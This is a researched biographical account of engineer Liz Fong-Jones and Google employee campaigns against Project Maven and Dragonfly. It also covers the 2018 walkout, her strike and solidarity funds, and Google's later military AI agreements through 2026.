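# Liz Fong-Jones and Tech-Worker Organizing Against Google's Project Maven and Dragonfly

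## Early career at Google and the Project Maven contract

Liz Fong-Jones (born 1987) is an engineer and labor organizer who worked at Google from 2008 to early 2019 and became one of its best-known employee advocates. In 2018 she took part in employee campaigns against Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. She has since worked at Honeycomb, a company whose software helps engineers find out why a running system behaves as it does. She has been a Technical Fellow there since January 2026, according to her *Intro to SRE*.

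Fong-Jones works in site reliability engineering (SRE), which involves keeping large online services running and measuring them against targets for how often they may fail. A team might decide that 99.9 percent of requests in a month should succeed. The other 0.1 percent is its "error budget", which in a 30-day month equals about 43 minutes of complete outage. Engineers can take risks with new features until failures use up the budget, after which repairs take priority.

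Fong-Jones started at Google as a systems administrator in Mountain View and later moved to its offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and New York. According to a DevOpsDays conference biography, *Liz Fong-Jones*, she worked on eight teams, including Google Flights and the Bigtable database. By 2018 she was a staff engineer in Google Cloud, the division at the centre of the Maven dispute.

Fong-Jones began organizing around 2010, over products that served some users badly. In 2011, as Google prepared to launch the social network Google+, she warned executives that requiring real names would expose vulnerable users to trolling and worse. Google argued that real names would promote civility. After a public outcry, she negotiated changes and explained them to worried colleagues, becoming an informal go-between for staff and management. In an interview, *Liz Fong-Jones*, she counts the end of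 the policy among her victories, and Kowitt (2019), in *Inside Google's Civil War*, also credits her with leading the effort. Users had pressed for the change too, and Google relaxed the rule in 2013 but dropped it only in 2014, as Privacy International recounts in *Real names and Google+*.

In December 2016, after Donald Trump's election, Fong-Jones signed the Never Again pledge. Its roughly 3,000 signers, all tech workers, promised not to build databases that would identify people by race, religion or national origin. She also contributed code that made it easier to verify who had signed. An organizer of the Maven protests, who spoke to the writer Ben Tarnoff under the pseudonym Kim, later called the Maven campaign "the Never Again pledge in action."

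### The know-your-rights training

Until 2017, Fong-Jones mostly raised complaints with management internally. That July, the engineer James Damore posted an internal memo that attributed the shortage of women in the industry to biology rather than bias. Google fired Damore. His sympathizers then leaked internal comments by Fong-Jones and other diversity advocates to right-wing news sites, and harassment and violent threats followed. The advocates repeatedly asked management to stop the leaks. Fong-Jones told Kowitt that it became clear the company "wasn't going to do anything."

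In October 2017 Fong-Jones arranged for Coworker.org, a labor group that usually works with low-wage employees, to train her colleagues in their legal rights. They also discussed a press strategy and how to organize inside the company.

The relevant law was the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects "concerted activity," or joint action by employees over working conditions. It generally covers employees, unionized or not, who talk to each other or to a journalist about pay, safety or harassment at work. But an employee who gives a reporter confidential product information, such as the plans for an unreleased service, may have no protection at all, and a purely moral objection to what the employer sells has a weaker claim to protection than a complaint about how the employer treats its staff. When Fong-Jones and the others complained about the colleagues who had leaked their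 comments, they reportedly learned that the law might protect those leaks too.

In January 2018 Fong-Jones and 14 other current and former employees described the harassment to Wired. Google employees had long treated unapproved contact with the press as taboo, so members of the group published an internal post to explain themselves. They wrote that they were discussing working conditions and still thought it wrong to leak product information. Fong-Jones firmly opposed product leaks, partly because they gave managers a reason to tell employees less.

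Maven was one of the riskier subjects for Fong-Jones to discuss publicly. When Fast Company asked her about it, she declined to discuss Google's product decisions, since "those are things that could potentially get me fired." She keeps the quotation among the press clippings on her website. Her public silence is therefore poor evidence that she stayed out of the campaign, but it means that much of what is known about her part in it comes from other people.

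### The subcontract and the first objectors

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were collecting more video than human analysts could watch. Its software was meant to detect vehicles and other objects, in as many as 38 categories, and to let the military track individuals as they came and went. Conger and Cameron were the first to report Google's involvement publicly, in the March 2018 Gizmodo article *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. The Pentagon had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017.

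Google had won its share of the work the previous September as a subcontractor through ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal the contract through this arrangement.

Fong-Jones reportedly heard about Project Maven in August 2017 from a small group of engineers who worked under Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. Kim dates the first internal dissent to September. Kim writes that over the following months, employees who objected, from the cloud division, the research groups Google Brain and DeepMind, and other parts of the company, took their concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed them. Kowitt also reports that several senior engineers escalated concerns before most of the company had heard of Maven.

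Early in 2018, a separate group of nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Maven did not depend on the feature. Google wanted it to compete for sensitive military contracts, including parts of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud deal worth more than $10 billion. According to one source in Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers out and said the company would postpone the feature. Another source said the engineers had only reduced its scope.

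Colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine, and Bloomberg's sources believed their boycott helped set off the larger protests. The sources would not name the nine, so their account is not evidence that Fong-Jones was one of them. It was also unclear how much the refusal could block, because the air gap was not especially hard to build and Google could have given the job to others. This is a problem for any argument that relies on engineers' leverage.

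### The internal post and the letter to Pichai

Most employees outside the cloud division learned of Maven in February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract, partly through an internal post by Fong-Jones. She expressed "grave concerns" that Google might be helping the US military carry out drone strikes. According to an account on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, other workers who saw the post said it drew attention to the project and that more employees then became concerned.

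Fong-Jones's post may not have been the only one, or the decisive one. Kowitt attributes the disclosure to a single unnamed employee, while Kim attributes it to the objectors who had made no progress with human resources, and describes them as writing together. There may well have been several posts within a few weeks. In all of these accounts, Fong-Jones spread the news of Maven widely inside Google, but others had already been objecting for months.

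Greene answered on the same internal network that the work was strictly non-offensive, and her reply soon reached The Intercept. A journalist there asked Fong-Jones for comment. She feared that management would feel cornered, and she reportedly offered to help executives find the leaker. Although she had criticized the contract, her offer was consistent with the distinction she and her colleagues had drawn in January between working conditions and products. Other opponents of Maven found the press more useful. Kim describes a group that tracked all the coverage, and says that outside reporting damaged the leadership's credibility as much as anything the organizers did.

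Google publicly maintained that its work on Maven was non-lethal and involved little new technology. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that Google was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only." Firstpost (2018) reported that executives also said it would help save lives. According to HuffPost India (2018), Google co-founder Sergey Brin argued that it was better for the world's militaries to work with an international company.

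The critics worried that software that picks people and vehicles out of drone footage helps someone decide whom to strike, even if Google built no weapons and a human checked the images first. Hundreds of academics who wrote in support of the employees went further, warning that the military would be "just a short step away" from drones that kill without human supervision. Much of the dispute was about whether analyzing footage could be treated as separate from the use of force that might follow, and the two sides never agreed.

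Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, circulated the petition that became the centre of the campaign. It was an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which said that "Google should not be in the business of war" and demanded that he cancel the contract. Kim says the employees behind the internal post helped put it together. Neither Kim nor Kowitt names Fong-Jones as an author.

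About a hundred people signed on the first night, Kim recalls, and a thousand within 24 hours. The weekly all-hands meeting, which employees call TGIF, was held that day. A woman who said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice employees had, beyond the question period, to explain why the project was wrong. Brin replied, in Kim's paraphrase, that being able to ask was the voice she had, and that very few companies would allow it. Kowitt describes the exchange similarly. The answer was arguably true, but it was poorly received. Another five or six hundred people signed that day and another thousand the next, and the total eventually reached nearly 5,000.

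Bloomberg News reported that the signers made up roughly 5 percent of Google's full-time staff when they numbered a little over 4,000. Some of the other 95 percent must have agreed and kept quiet, but nobody measured how many, and some employees thought the contract acceptable.

### Town halls, resignations and the decision not to renew

Employees at offices from Seattle to Zurich now started their own efforts. Some made sure a question about Maven came up at every TGIF by submitting questions and getting colleagues to vote for them. Others handed out stickers, kept count of the people who had quit, or joked about the contract on Google's internal meme generator. According to Kim, leadership began to use the memes as one measure of how much staff were talking about the project.

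Management responded with three two-hour town halls open to any employee, one each for the American, European and Asian offices. Participants began in small groups and then questioned executives. The executives said that the ethics were complicated, that they were drafting principles for military work, and that they could not pause the business in the meantime. Kim, who was not a neutral observer, says that almost nobody took management's side. One woman who had worked at Google for thirteen years told the executives that for the first time she did not trust them. Some employees outside the United States were also not persuaded by the argument that Google was supporting "our" military.

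The campaign became fully public in April, when The New York Times obtained the letter. That month the Tech Workers Coalition, a labor advocacy group, launched a petition against Maven for workers at other companies, and the academics' letter followed in May. Kim thought the academics mattered a great deal because they gave the employees expert backing. Terry Winograd, who had been Google co-founder Larry Page's graduate adviser, was among the signers.

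Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but later reports said Google expected $15 million initially and as much as $250 million eventually. Defense One, a news site that covers the military, reported on 12 April that Maven was a pilot for further work with the Pentagon, and Kim says that employees came to see it as an audition for JEDI. In an internal email on 8 June, Greene conceded that "I did not always have accurate information" about Maven. She wrote that she had not corrected the figure sooner because the correction would have leaked. For the employees, this was probably the most damaging part of the affair, since management had asked them to take its word that the project was small and harmless.

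*Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported in mid-May that some employees had left over Maven. According to Firstpost, a person familiar with the deal put the number at 13 or more. Tarnoff writes of "dozens", but the lower figure has a clearer source. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined in 2011, quit in April and complained that managers had said too little about the contract and how the Pentagon was using Google's software. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, resigned after finding that her own work would have enabled later stages of Maven, which she called "such a betrayal". Fong-Jones stayed at Google throughout the campaign.

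On 1 June 2018 Greene told employees at a weekly meeting that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. She said the backlash had been bad for the company and that Google had pursued the deal when it was actively seeking military work, according to three attendees whose account appears in Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Kim had not expected the decision, and some of the organizers had been losing heart. They did not get everything they asked for, because the letter demanded cancellation and Google intended to finish the work it had agreed to do.

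Six days later Pichai published the AI Principles, which listed seven objectives for Google's use of AI and four kinds of application it would not pursue. The four included weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people," and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, as SecurityWeek's *Google Won't Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons* noted. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, gave customers the same assurance. If Maven's purpose was to flag images for human review, as Google had said all along, the ban on weapons would not clearly have excluded it.

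Pichai later played down the protest. "We don't run the company by referendum," he told a New York Times conference that autumn, explaining that he had listened to the people actually building AI. This is hard to reconcile with what Greene reportedly told staff on 1 June. There is some reason to believe her explanation, because she gave it on the day of the announcement and it was awkward for an executive who had made government contracts central to her strategy. The two explanations may overlap more than Pichai implied, since people from Google Brain and DeepMind had been among the first to object.

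A Recode reporter who heard Fong-Jones speak in January 2019 wrote that she had helped to wage the campaign "along with Whittaker and others," and the other evidence supports giving her about that much credit for the outcome. Her post helped turn a dispute among specialists into a company-wide one. The petition was Whittaker's project, and the refusals and resignations were other engineers' decisions.

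Project Maven continued. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported on an internal email about the project's transfer to another contractor, which would still use Google's cloud servers for some of the work. Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) wrote that Google had a new AI contract with the Pentagon by 2026.

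## Project Dragonfly, the 2018 walkout and the resignation from Google

At the start of August 2018, two months after Google decided not to renew the Maven contract, The Intercept reported that the company was building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. It was another project that managers had kept from most employees, who learned about it from the press. Google had run a censored search service in China from 2006 until 2010, when it pulled out over censorship and the hacking of its systems. Colin McMillen, an engineer who was new to the company in 2010, told Kowitt that the withdrawal put Google's motto, "Don't be evil," into practice.

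Dragonfly was a search app for phones. It would leave out websites that China's national internet filter, the Great Firewall, already blocked, and tell users that some results were missing. It would show no results for blacklisted terms such as "human rights" and "student protest." The app would link people's searches to their phone numbers and track their location. It would depend on a Chinese partner company, probably with data centers in Beijing or Shanghai, where the government could easily obtain the records.

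Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly. The Intercept's anonymous source feared that "what is done in China will become a template for many other nations." The Intercept later reported that managers quickly tried to cut off employees' access to documents about the project after the story came out.

About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest that month, while others supported a return to China. Google maintained that the project was exploratory and therefore still confidential. But in July Ben Gomes, the head of search, had told the people working on it to have the app ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed," and they were working towards a launch between January and April 2019.

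Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned and wrote to a Senate committee in September asking for more oversight of the industry. He believed he was the sixth or seventh employee to cite Dragonfly as a reason for leaving. Fong-Jones spoke to BuzzFeed News in August about the spread of organizing at technology companies, but she did not publicly join the campaign against Dragonfly until November.

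### The Google Walkout

On 25 October 2018 The New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, $90 million when he left, even though it believed a credible accusation of sexual misconduct had been made against him. Rubin disputed parts of the report. Fong-Jones told the newspaper that covering up harassment made people afraid to report it.

The Google Walkout followed a week later, on 1 November. It began with about 100 people in Tokyo and ended in Sydney some 25 hours later. About 20,000 employees in 50 cities took part, or one in five of Google's employees according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group.

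The Rubin payment triggered the walkout, but Maven and Dragonfly had already damaged employees' trust in management. Kowitt identifies secrecy as the common complaint. The allegation that Dragonfly's privacy reviewers were sidelined only became public on 29 November, four weeks after the walkout, so it cannot have been one of the causes, although some later accounts list it as one.

The organizers wanted Google to end forced arbitration, which required employees to settle disputes with the company privately instead of in court. They also wanted an employee representative on the board of directors. Pichai sent staff a supportive memo before the protest, and Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, walked out with her team. Some organizers resented this and asked why an executive with Porat's power did not simply meet the demands.

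Within days Google dropped forced arbitration for sexual harassment claims. Critics complained that the change left out contractors and did nothing about other kinds of discrimination. In February 2019 Google extended the change to all employment disputes for current and future employees. Kowitt counts the end of forced arbitration as the only demand Google met. Google did not put an employee on its board, which became Fong-Jones's main reason for leaving.

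### The November letter and the privacy reviewers

On 27 November, as Amnesty International was organizing protests against Dragonfly in several countries, a group of employees published an open letter, *We are Google employees. Google must drop Dragonfly*. Fong-Jones signed it as a "Staff Developer Advocate," a job helping outside engineers use a company's products. The letter had more than 600 signatures by 30 November and more than 700 a few days later.

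The signers wrote that their objection was "not about China" but about technology that helps the powerful oppress the vulnerable anywhere. They argued that accepting China's terms would make it harder for Google to refuse other governments. Chinese law would also require Google to give the authorities ready access to user data, making the company complicit in human rights abuses. They demanded that Google cancel the project and added that "we deserve to know what we're building."

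Signing was a risk for Fong-Jones because it meant criticizing a product under her own name and job title. She had earlier refused to discuss Maven with the press because she could lose her job for it.

Two days later, The Intercept published *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Google normally requires legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product before launch. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company, was responsible for writing Dragonfly's privacy review in 2017. He said Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be a formality. When Beaumont heard what the reviewers planned to examine, including whether Chinese users would control their own data, he reportedly replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

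Zunger's team wrote a report of more than a dozen pages, which concluded that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to act as part of their policing and surveillance system. In Europe or North America, Google could challenge a government's request for data in court or tell users how officials might use their data. In China it would probably be unable to do either. Zunger planned to present the findings to Pichai and other senior executives, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. It took place in June 2017, but nobody told Zunger or the security team, so they missed it. He left Google soon afterwards for a job he had already accepted, and said that he would probably have resigned in protest otherwise.

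Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions. Caesar Sengupta, a Google executive, then wrote on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security." *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (2018) points out that he mentioned working on Dragonfly but not his leading role in it. Google also denied that it had threatened to fire employees who discussed the project with colleagues. The Intercept's account is better supported than the denials, because Zunger spoke on the record and three people who still worked at Google independently backed up what he said about Beaumont.

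### The strike fund

Fong-Jones responded on Twitter within hours, calling for a strike if managers pressured the privacy and security teams into approving Dragonfly or launched it without their review. Her position was narrower than that of the letter she had just signed, which called for Google to cancel the project whatever the reviewers thought.

The walkout had lasted only part of a day, but workers in a longer strike would lose wages and perhaps their jobs. Fong-Jones asked colleagues to think about a strike fund and a fund for people who resigned together, and offered to match the first $100,000 they pledged. She was especially concerned about foreign professionals on H-1B visas, which require a sponsoring employer. If they lose their jobs, they may have to leave the United States unless they quickly find another sponsor.

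Colleagues pledged the first $100,000 in about three hours. The reported totals then vary, mostly because of when reporters asked and whether they counted Fong-Jones's match:

| Date | Pledged by others | With the $100,000 match |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2018 | $115,000 from 21 people | $215,000 |
| 30 November 2018 | $125,000 from 23 people | $225,000 |
| 3 December 2018 | about $150,000 | about $250,000 |

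The first figure comes from The Verge's *Google employees raise more than $200,000 in pledges for strike fund* (2018), and the second from The Hill. Two people in each group were former employees. Fast Company's *Meet the Google engineer getting its workers ready to strike* gave the third total, about $250,000, without a breakdown. But in February 2019 Fong-Jones described $100,000 of her own and another $150,000 from other workers, which adds up to the same amount.

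The early donors had pledged an average of about $5,500 each, so the money came from a small number of well-paid people. At $5,000 a person, $250,000 would support only 50 strikers. The pledges were not binding, and Fong-Jones still had to consult lawyers and experienced labor organizers about how to set up a fund. She told Fast Company that she wanted people to "feel empowered to speak up about issues in the future," whether about privacy and security or working conditions. The strike over Dragonfly never happened, because Google did not launch the app.

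### How Dragonfly ended

*Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (The Intercept, 2018) reported that by mid-December the project had lost the data it depended on. The data came from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google had bought in 2008. The site sent visitors' searches on to Baidu, China's leading search engine, but Google appears to have stored them first.

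Dragonfly's engineers took samples of these searches and looked at which websites Google would show for them. They then used a tool called BeaconTower to check which of those sites the Great Firewall blocked, and listed thousands for the app to remove. Google's rules required privacy staff to review this use of people's searches, but they learned of it only when The Intercept revealed it in August.

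The privacy team confronted the executives in charge, and after a series of discussions Google barred the engineers from using the data. The engineers instead had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia. These were so different from searches in China that the engineers could hardly improve the app's accuracy. Google moved several groups of engineers to projects for other countries, including India and Brazil. According to Kowitt, everyone on Dragonfly had heard by the end of the year that they were being reassigned.

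Google took longer to say publicly that the project was over. In December Pichai told Congress there were no plans to launch "right now." In March 2019 the company told The Verge it was doing no work on Dragonfly, and in July Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate committee, "We have terminated Project Dragonfly." In *Google Has 'Terminated' Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*, Harding (2019) wrote that employees and public opinion had "no doubt" strongly influenced the decision, but cited nobody involved in making it.

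The privacy dispute has the most direct evidence behind it. Two people familiar with the project told The Intercept that the dispute had effectively ended the work, and one said the loss of the data had "stopped progress." The dispute was a form of staff pressure, but it came from specialists whose job was to review privacy issues, and it began in August, before the public letter and the strike fund.

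The evidence that the wider employee campaign had an effect is weaker. Two sources said the leaks and the backlash inside and outside Google appeared to have made executives shelve the launch, at least for a time. Another employee said the leadership's "biggest fear" had been that internal opposition would slow the project. None of them mentioned the strike fund. It is also hard to estimate how much employees contributed to the backlash, since human rights groups, senators from both parties and Vice President Mike Pence had all attacked Dragonfly.

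Pressure from Congress probably made it harder for Google to revive the project, but the December hearing came months after the privacy dispute started. Google still needed Beijing's approval, which the US-China trade war had delayed, so the app might have missed its launch date anyway.

The original leak probably mattered more than any petition. It started the public backlash, and the privacy team learned about the 265.com data from The Intercept's further reporting. This was awkward for Fong-Jones, who opposed leaks about products. In February 2019, she said it was painful that the person who exposed Dragonfly had not felt safe raising it internally first.

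### The resignation and the Medium essay

Fong-Jones had also said she would resign on 1 February 2019 unless Google put an employee on its board. She estimated that leaving would cost her half a million dollars in stock that she had not yet received. She wrote that if managers did not let the Dragonfly reviewers do their jobs, it would be another sign that resigning was right.

On 3 January 2019 she announced that she was leaving, citing a "lack of accountability and oversight" at the company. She was also exhausted, and Packt Hub reported that she described her activism on Twitter as "second shift work." She had accepted a job at Honeycomb but offered to reconsider if Google agreed to the board seat, which it did not do.

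Fong-Jones's notice period was due to end on 1 February. She alleged that Google's human resources department tried to push her out sooner, and she filed a retaliation claim. Google investigated and called the claim unfounded, but it was judging its own conduct, so its finding does not settle the dispute. She later accepted a stock grant worth about $100,000 to leave early.

Because of this agreement, her last working day was probably before 1 February. Business Insider India's *A prominent former Googler says she has 'grave concerns'* (2019) and Packt Hub both date her departure to January. Recode still described her as a Google employee on 18 January, so she most likely left in the second half of the month.

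Fong-Jones explained her decision in an essay on Medium on 13 February. She wrote of "grave concerns about how strategic decisions are made at Google today" and described a pattern that went back to Google+. Employees would warn about a product, and management would ignore them until there was a public outcry, then ask them for help. The Pentagon contract, the China project and harassment on internal message boards had made relations worse over the previous two years, but she wrote that the Rubin payment "utterly shattered employees' trust and goodwill."

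Packt Hub's *I can no longer bail out a raft with a teaspoon* takes its title from Liz Fong-Jones's description of trying to fix Google while its leaders did more damage. In the essay, she criticized Google for asking the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law, to overturn a ruling that let employees organize over company email. She predicted a "catastrophic loss of long-tenured employees" unless Google changed how it was run, though she thought the labor movement there was stronger than ever. She announced that her $100,000 payout would go to Google workers who faced retaliation for organizing, especially contractors and people on H-1B visas.

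### The Solidarity Fund

Turning the pledges into a working fund took just over two years. Fong-Jones did not want to manage a large pool of money alone, so she turned to Coworker.org, the labor group that had trained her colleagues in 2017. Its staff spent about a year on the legal questions and decided to set up a separate nonprofit. The Coworker Solidarity Fund became a legal entity in 2020 and began taking applications that December, according to its own history in *Worker Funds*. Fong-Jones became president of the fund's board, which Whittaker also joined.

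By then the founders had widened the fund's purpose. Fong-Jones said she had realized that "there are so many more people other than Google workers who need this assistance." The fund accepts applications from people in any job at a technology company, whether employed directly or through a contractor, who organize with coworkers to improve conditions. Committees of workers help choose the recipients. Most stipends are a single payment of $2,500, which people can spend on legal fees, travel to meetings or a phone their employer cannot monitor. The stipend is closer to a small grant for activists than to a traditional strike fund, which replaces wages for as long as a strike lasts. Applicants also need a US bank account, which rules out many of the overseas employees who joined the walkout.

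Vanian (2022), in *Big Tech workers at their breaking point are using a new arsenal*, reported that Fong-Jones started the fund with $100,000 from stock she cashed out on leaving Google. This appears to be the same money as the exit grant and the payout in her essay, and she probably used it to match her colleagues' pledges, as she had promised.

It is less clear what happened to the other $150,000. By January 2022 the fund had raised about $550,000, including $350,000 from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization set up by eBay's founder. If the total includes Fong-Jones's $100,000, everyone else had given only about $100,000, and some of the 2018 pledges never reached the fund.

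At that point it had paid $140,000 to 56 people. About half of the initial money went to Amazon workers, including Jordan Flowers, a New York warehouse worker who had walked out in March 2020 over pandemic safety. Flowers, who was on disability leave with lupus and struggling to pay rent, told Vanian that the stipend made it possible to attend more rallies. A separate emergency fund for Apple and Netflix employees had paid $45,000 to nine people.

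In 2022 the organization added a fund for Starbucks employees, which supported more than 60 of them that year. It later created one for Google workers affected by firings after protests over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Coworker Solidarity Fund now reports that it has paid more than $900,000 to over 300 workers, or roughly $3,000 each. All six funds on its website are currently closed to applications but are listed as reopening soon.

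## The argument for worker power and Google's return to military AI

The Solidarity Fund helps workers with the costs of organizing. In talks and interviews between 2018 and 2020, Fong-Jones explained why she thought organizing could work, though she never published the argument in one piece. She argued that engineers have bargaining power and should use it early and inside the company, that each success encourages workers elsewhere, and that lasting influence needs formal rights.

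"We're expensive to replace, and that's where a lot of our power comes from," Fong-Jones told Fast Company in the autumn of 2018. In *Organizing for Your Ethical Principles*, a talk at a New York software conference that June, Fong-Jones (2018) estimated that replacing one engineer costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Her slides also noted a limit to this power, citing Lanetix, a small software company that had laid off engineers during a union drive. Threatening to leave gives workers little leverage over an employer that is prepared to lose the whole team.

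The advice to object early came from her work in SRE. "Ethics crises are a process failure," she told the conference. Software teams test their code continuously because faults are easier to fix before release, and she wanted them to examine ethical problems the same way. She advised engineers to build networks outside their own teams, find out who actually makes a decision, assume good faith and suggest other ways to reach the same goal. If that failed, they could petition, go to the press, complain to regulators, directors or shareholders, or quit.

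Fong-Jones called a petition signed by 5 percent of staff, about the share that had signed the Maven letter, a "credible threat." She was more wary of the press, because public pressure can make executives refuse to compromise. That August she told WIRED that a dispute reaching the news was "a failure mode that indicates management intransigence." Many of her colleagues seem to have agreed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Silicon Valley employees increasingly push companies on ethics*, from July 2018, reported that many Google employees would rather be heard internally and earlier in a product's development.

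Fong-Jones also believed that successful organizing would spread. In August 2018 she told BuzzFeed News that people who see "successful, worker-organized efforts" are more likely to try organizing at their own companies. Some evidence supports this. By July more than 300 Microsoft workers had complained about contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and Amazon employees had protested against the sale of facial recognition software to police. But the Microsoft workers had a strong reason of their own, because ICE had just been separating families at the Mexican border, so it is hard to say how much Google's example contributed.

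Her case for formal power grew stronger after the walkout. In February 2019 she supported an investor's plan to put an employee on Google's board, saying employees had a perspective "not currently heard at the table." According to PRI's *Non-Management Employee Representative Director at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a proposal that only asked the board to include ordinary employees among its initial candidates won 2.55 percent of the shareholder vote. Page and Brin control about half the votes through special shares, so the proposal could not have passed without them, but most other shareholders did not support it either.

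In April 2019 Fong-Jones signed a letter opposing the appointment of the Heritage Foundation's president to Google's new AI advisory council. She told Fortune (2019) that employees had been asking Google to include them and marginalized people in its discussions of AI. Google disbanded the council that month.

She was less specific about works councils. *Organizing for Your Ethical Principles* (Fong-Jones and Gorcenski, 2020), an updated version of the talk, listed European Works Councils among workers' legal protections but did not propose them for the United States. Google later signed its first agreement for such a council. According to UNI Europa, a federation of European trade unions, the agreement gives employees the right to be informed and consulted about decisions that affect them. After consulting them, management can still proceed without their consent.

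### Leaks and the limits of early objection

Employees can object early only if they know what the company is doing, and most of Google's staff learned of Dragonfly from the kind of leak that Fong-Jones opposed.

An incident in August 2018 supports her view that leaks make managers more secretive. Brin and Pichai were speaking at TGIF, the weekly all-hands meeting, when employees realized that someone was leaking the two men's remarks to a New York Times reporter, who was posting them live. One employee swore at the leaker, and colleagues applauded. McMillen told Kowitt that the leak "ruined TGIF forever," because executives would no longer say anything interesting there.

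In February 2019, Fong-Jones told Amanda Weston of the news site Cheddar that the person who exposed Dragonfly "didn't feel safe whistleblowing internally." She called this "a really dark turn for the company" and argued that public backlash is much worse when people cannot raise concerns early.

In her answer she blames management for the leak, which is fair, but she does not say what an employee in that position should do. In her 2018 slides she advised potential whistleblowers to be prepared to resign or lose their jobs. In the 2020 version she added that legal protection covers only breaches of the law, and much of what worried employees about Dragonfly may have been legal.

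Fear was also only part of the problem. Zunger's privacy team and the first objectors to Maven all spoke up early and internally, but the balance of power changed only after many more people found out. Her argument therefore seems to depend on either leaks as a last resort or a right to information that managers cannot withhold. An employee on the board might have that right, but directors must usually keep company plans confidential and might not be able to warn their colleagues.

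### Dismissals and the end of the weapons pledge

Google's relations with its organizers worsened soon after Fong-Jones left. In April 2019 Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, who had helped plan the walkout, accused the company of retaliation. Whittaker wrote that she had been told to abandon her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay, and Stapleton wrote that she had faced a demotion. Google denied retaliating.

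On 25 November 2019 Google fired four employees. It had earlier suspended two of them, Rebecca Rivers and Laurence Berland, for "allegedly accessing and sharing data without permission," according to Workers World's *Google workers vow to fight firings of activist co-workers*. Their colleagues said the real reason for the firings was their organizing, including their opposition to Google's work with ICE. Workers World openly sided with the four, and its account does not establish which explanation is right.

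In January 2021, employees and contractors formed the Alphabet Workers Union. It had just over a thousand members by 2025, too few to make Google bargain with it, but it has won at least one dispute. McMurtry (2025), the union's communications chair, writes in *Empowered Workers Are a Bulwark Against Illegal Monopoly* that Google had forbidden employees to discuss the government's antitrust case against it. Google withdrew the rule after the union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. The example fits the law's distinction between working conditions and products.

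The protests against Project Nimbus were about a product, so employees had less legal protection. Google and Amazon signed the $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel in 2021. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), its terms prevented the companies from shutting down services or denying them to particular government bodies. This made the contract harder to stop than Maven, which Google could allow to expire. Google said the work was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads." An employee writing in The Nation (2024) disputed that and pointed to Time magazine's report of a direct contract with Israel's defence ministry.

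In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York, Sunnyvale and Seattle. According to *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts* (Hendrix, 2026), police arrested nine people, and Google fired 28 workers and then roughly 20 more. The fired workers called this retaliation. In 2018, by contrast, Google's chief financial officer had joined the walkout, though the comparison is inexact because a sit-in disrupts an office more than a short walkout does. If workers are more likely to organize after seeing others win, the 2024 firings probably made them less likely to.

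Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership," as quoted in Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026). Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles," according to Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, pointed out the contradiction on an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed.

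The pledge had been the most important written result of the Maven campaign, and Google could delete it without anyone else's consent. Fong-Jones and Gorcenski had warned in 2020 that ethics codes "are not enough."

### The 2026 Pentagon agreement

In early 2026, about 1,500 Google employees signed a petition against the company's contracts with ICE and the border agency. A software engineer who helped organize it told Hendrix that Google's leadership had not responded and that employees were sick of "learning what our company does from the news."

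They soon had another example when, in late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." The agreement says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), legal experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said Google would also have to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use.

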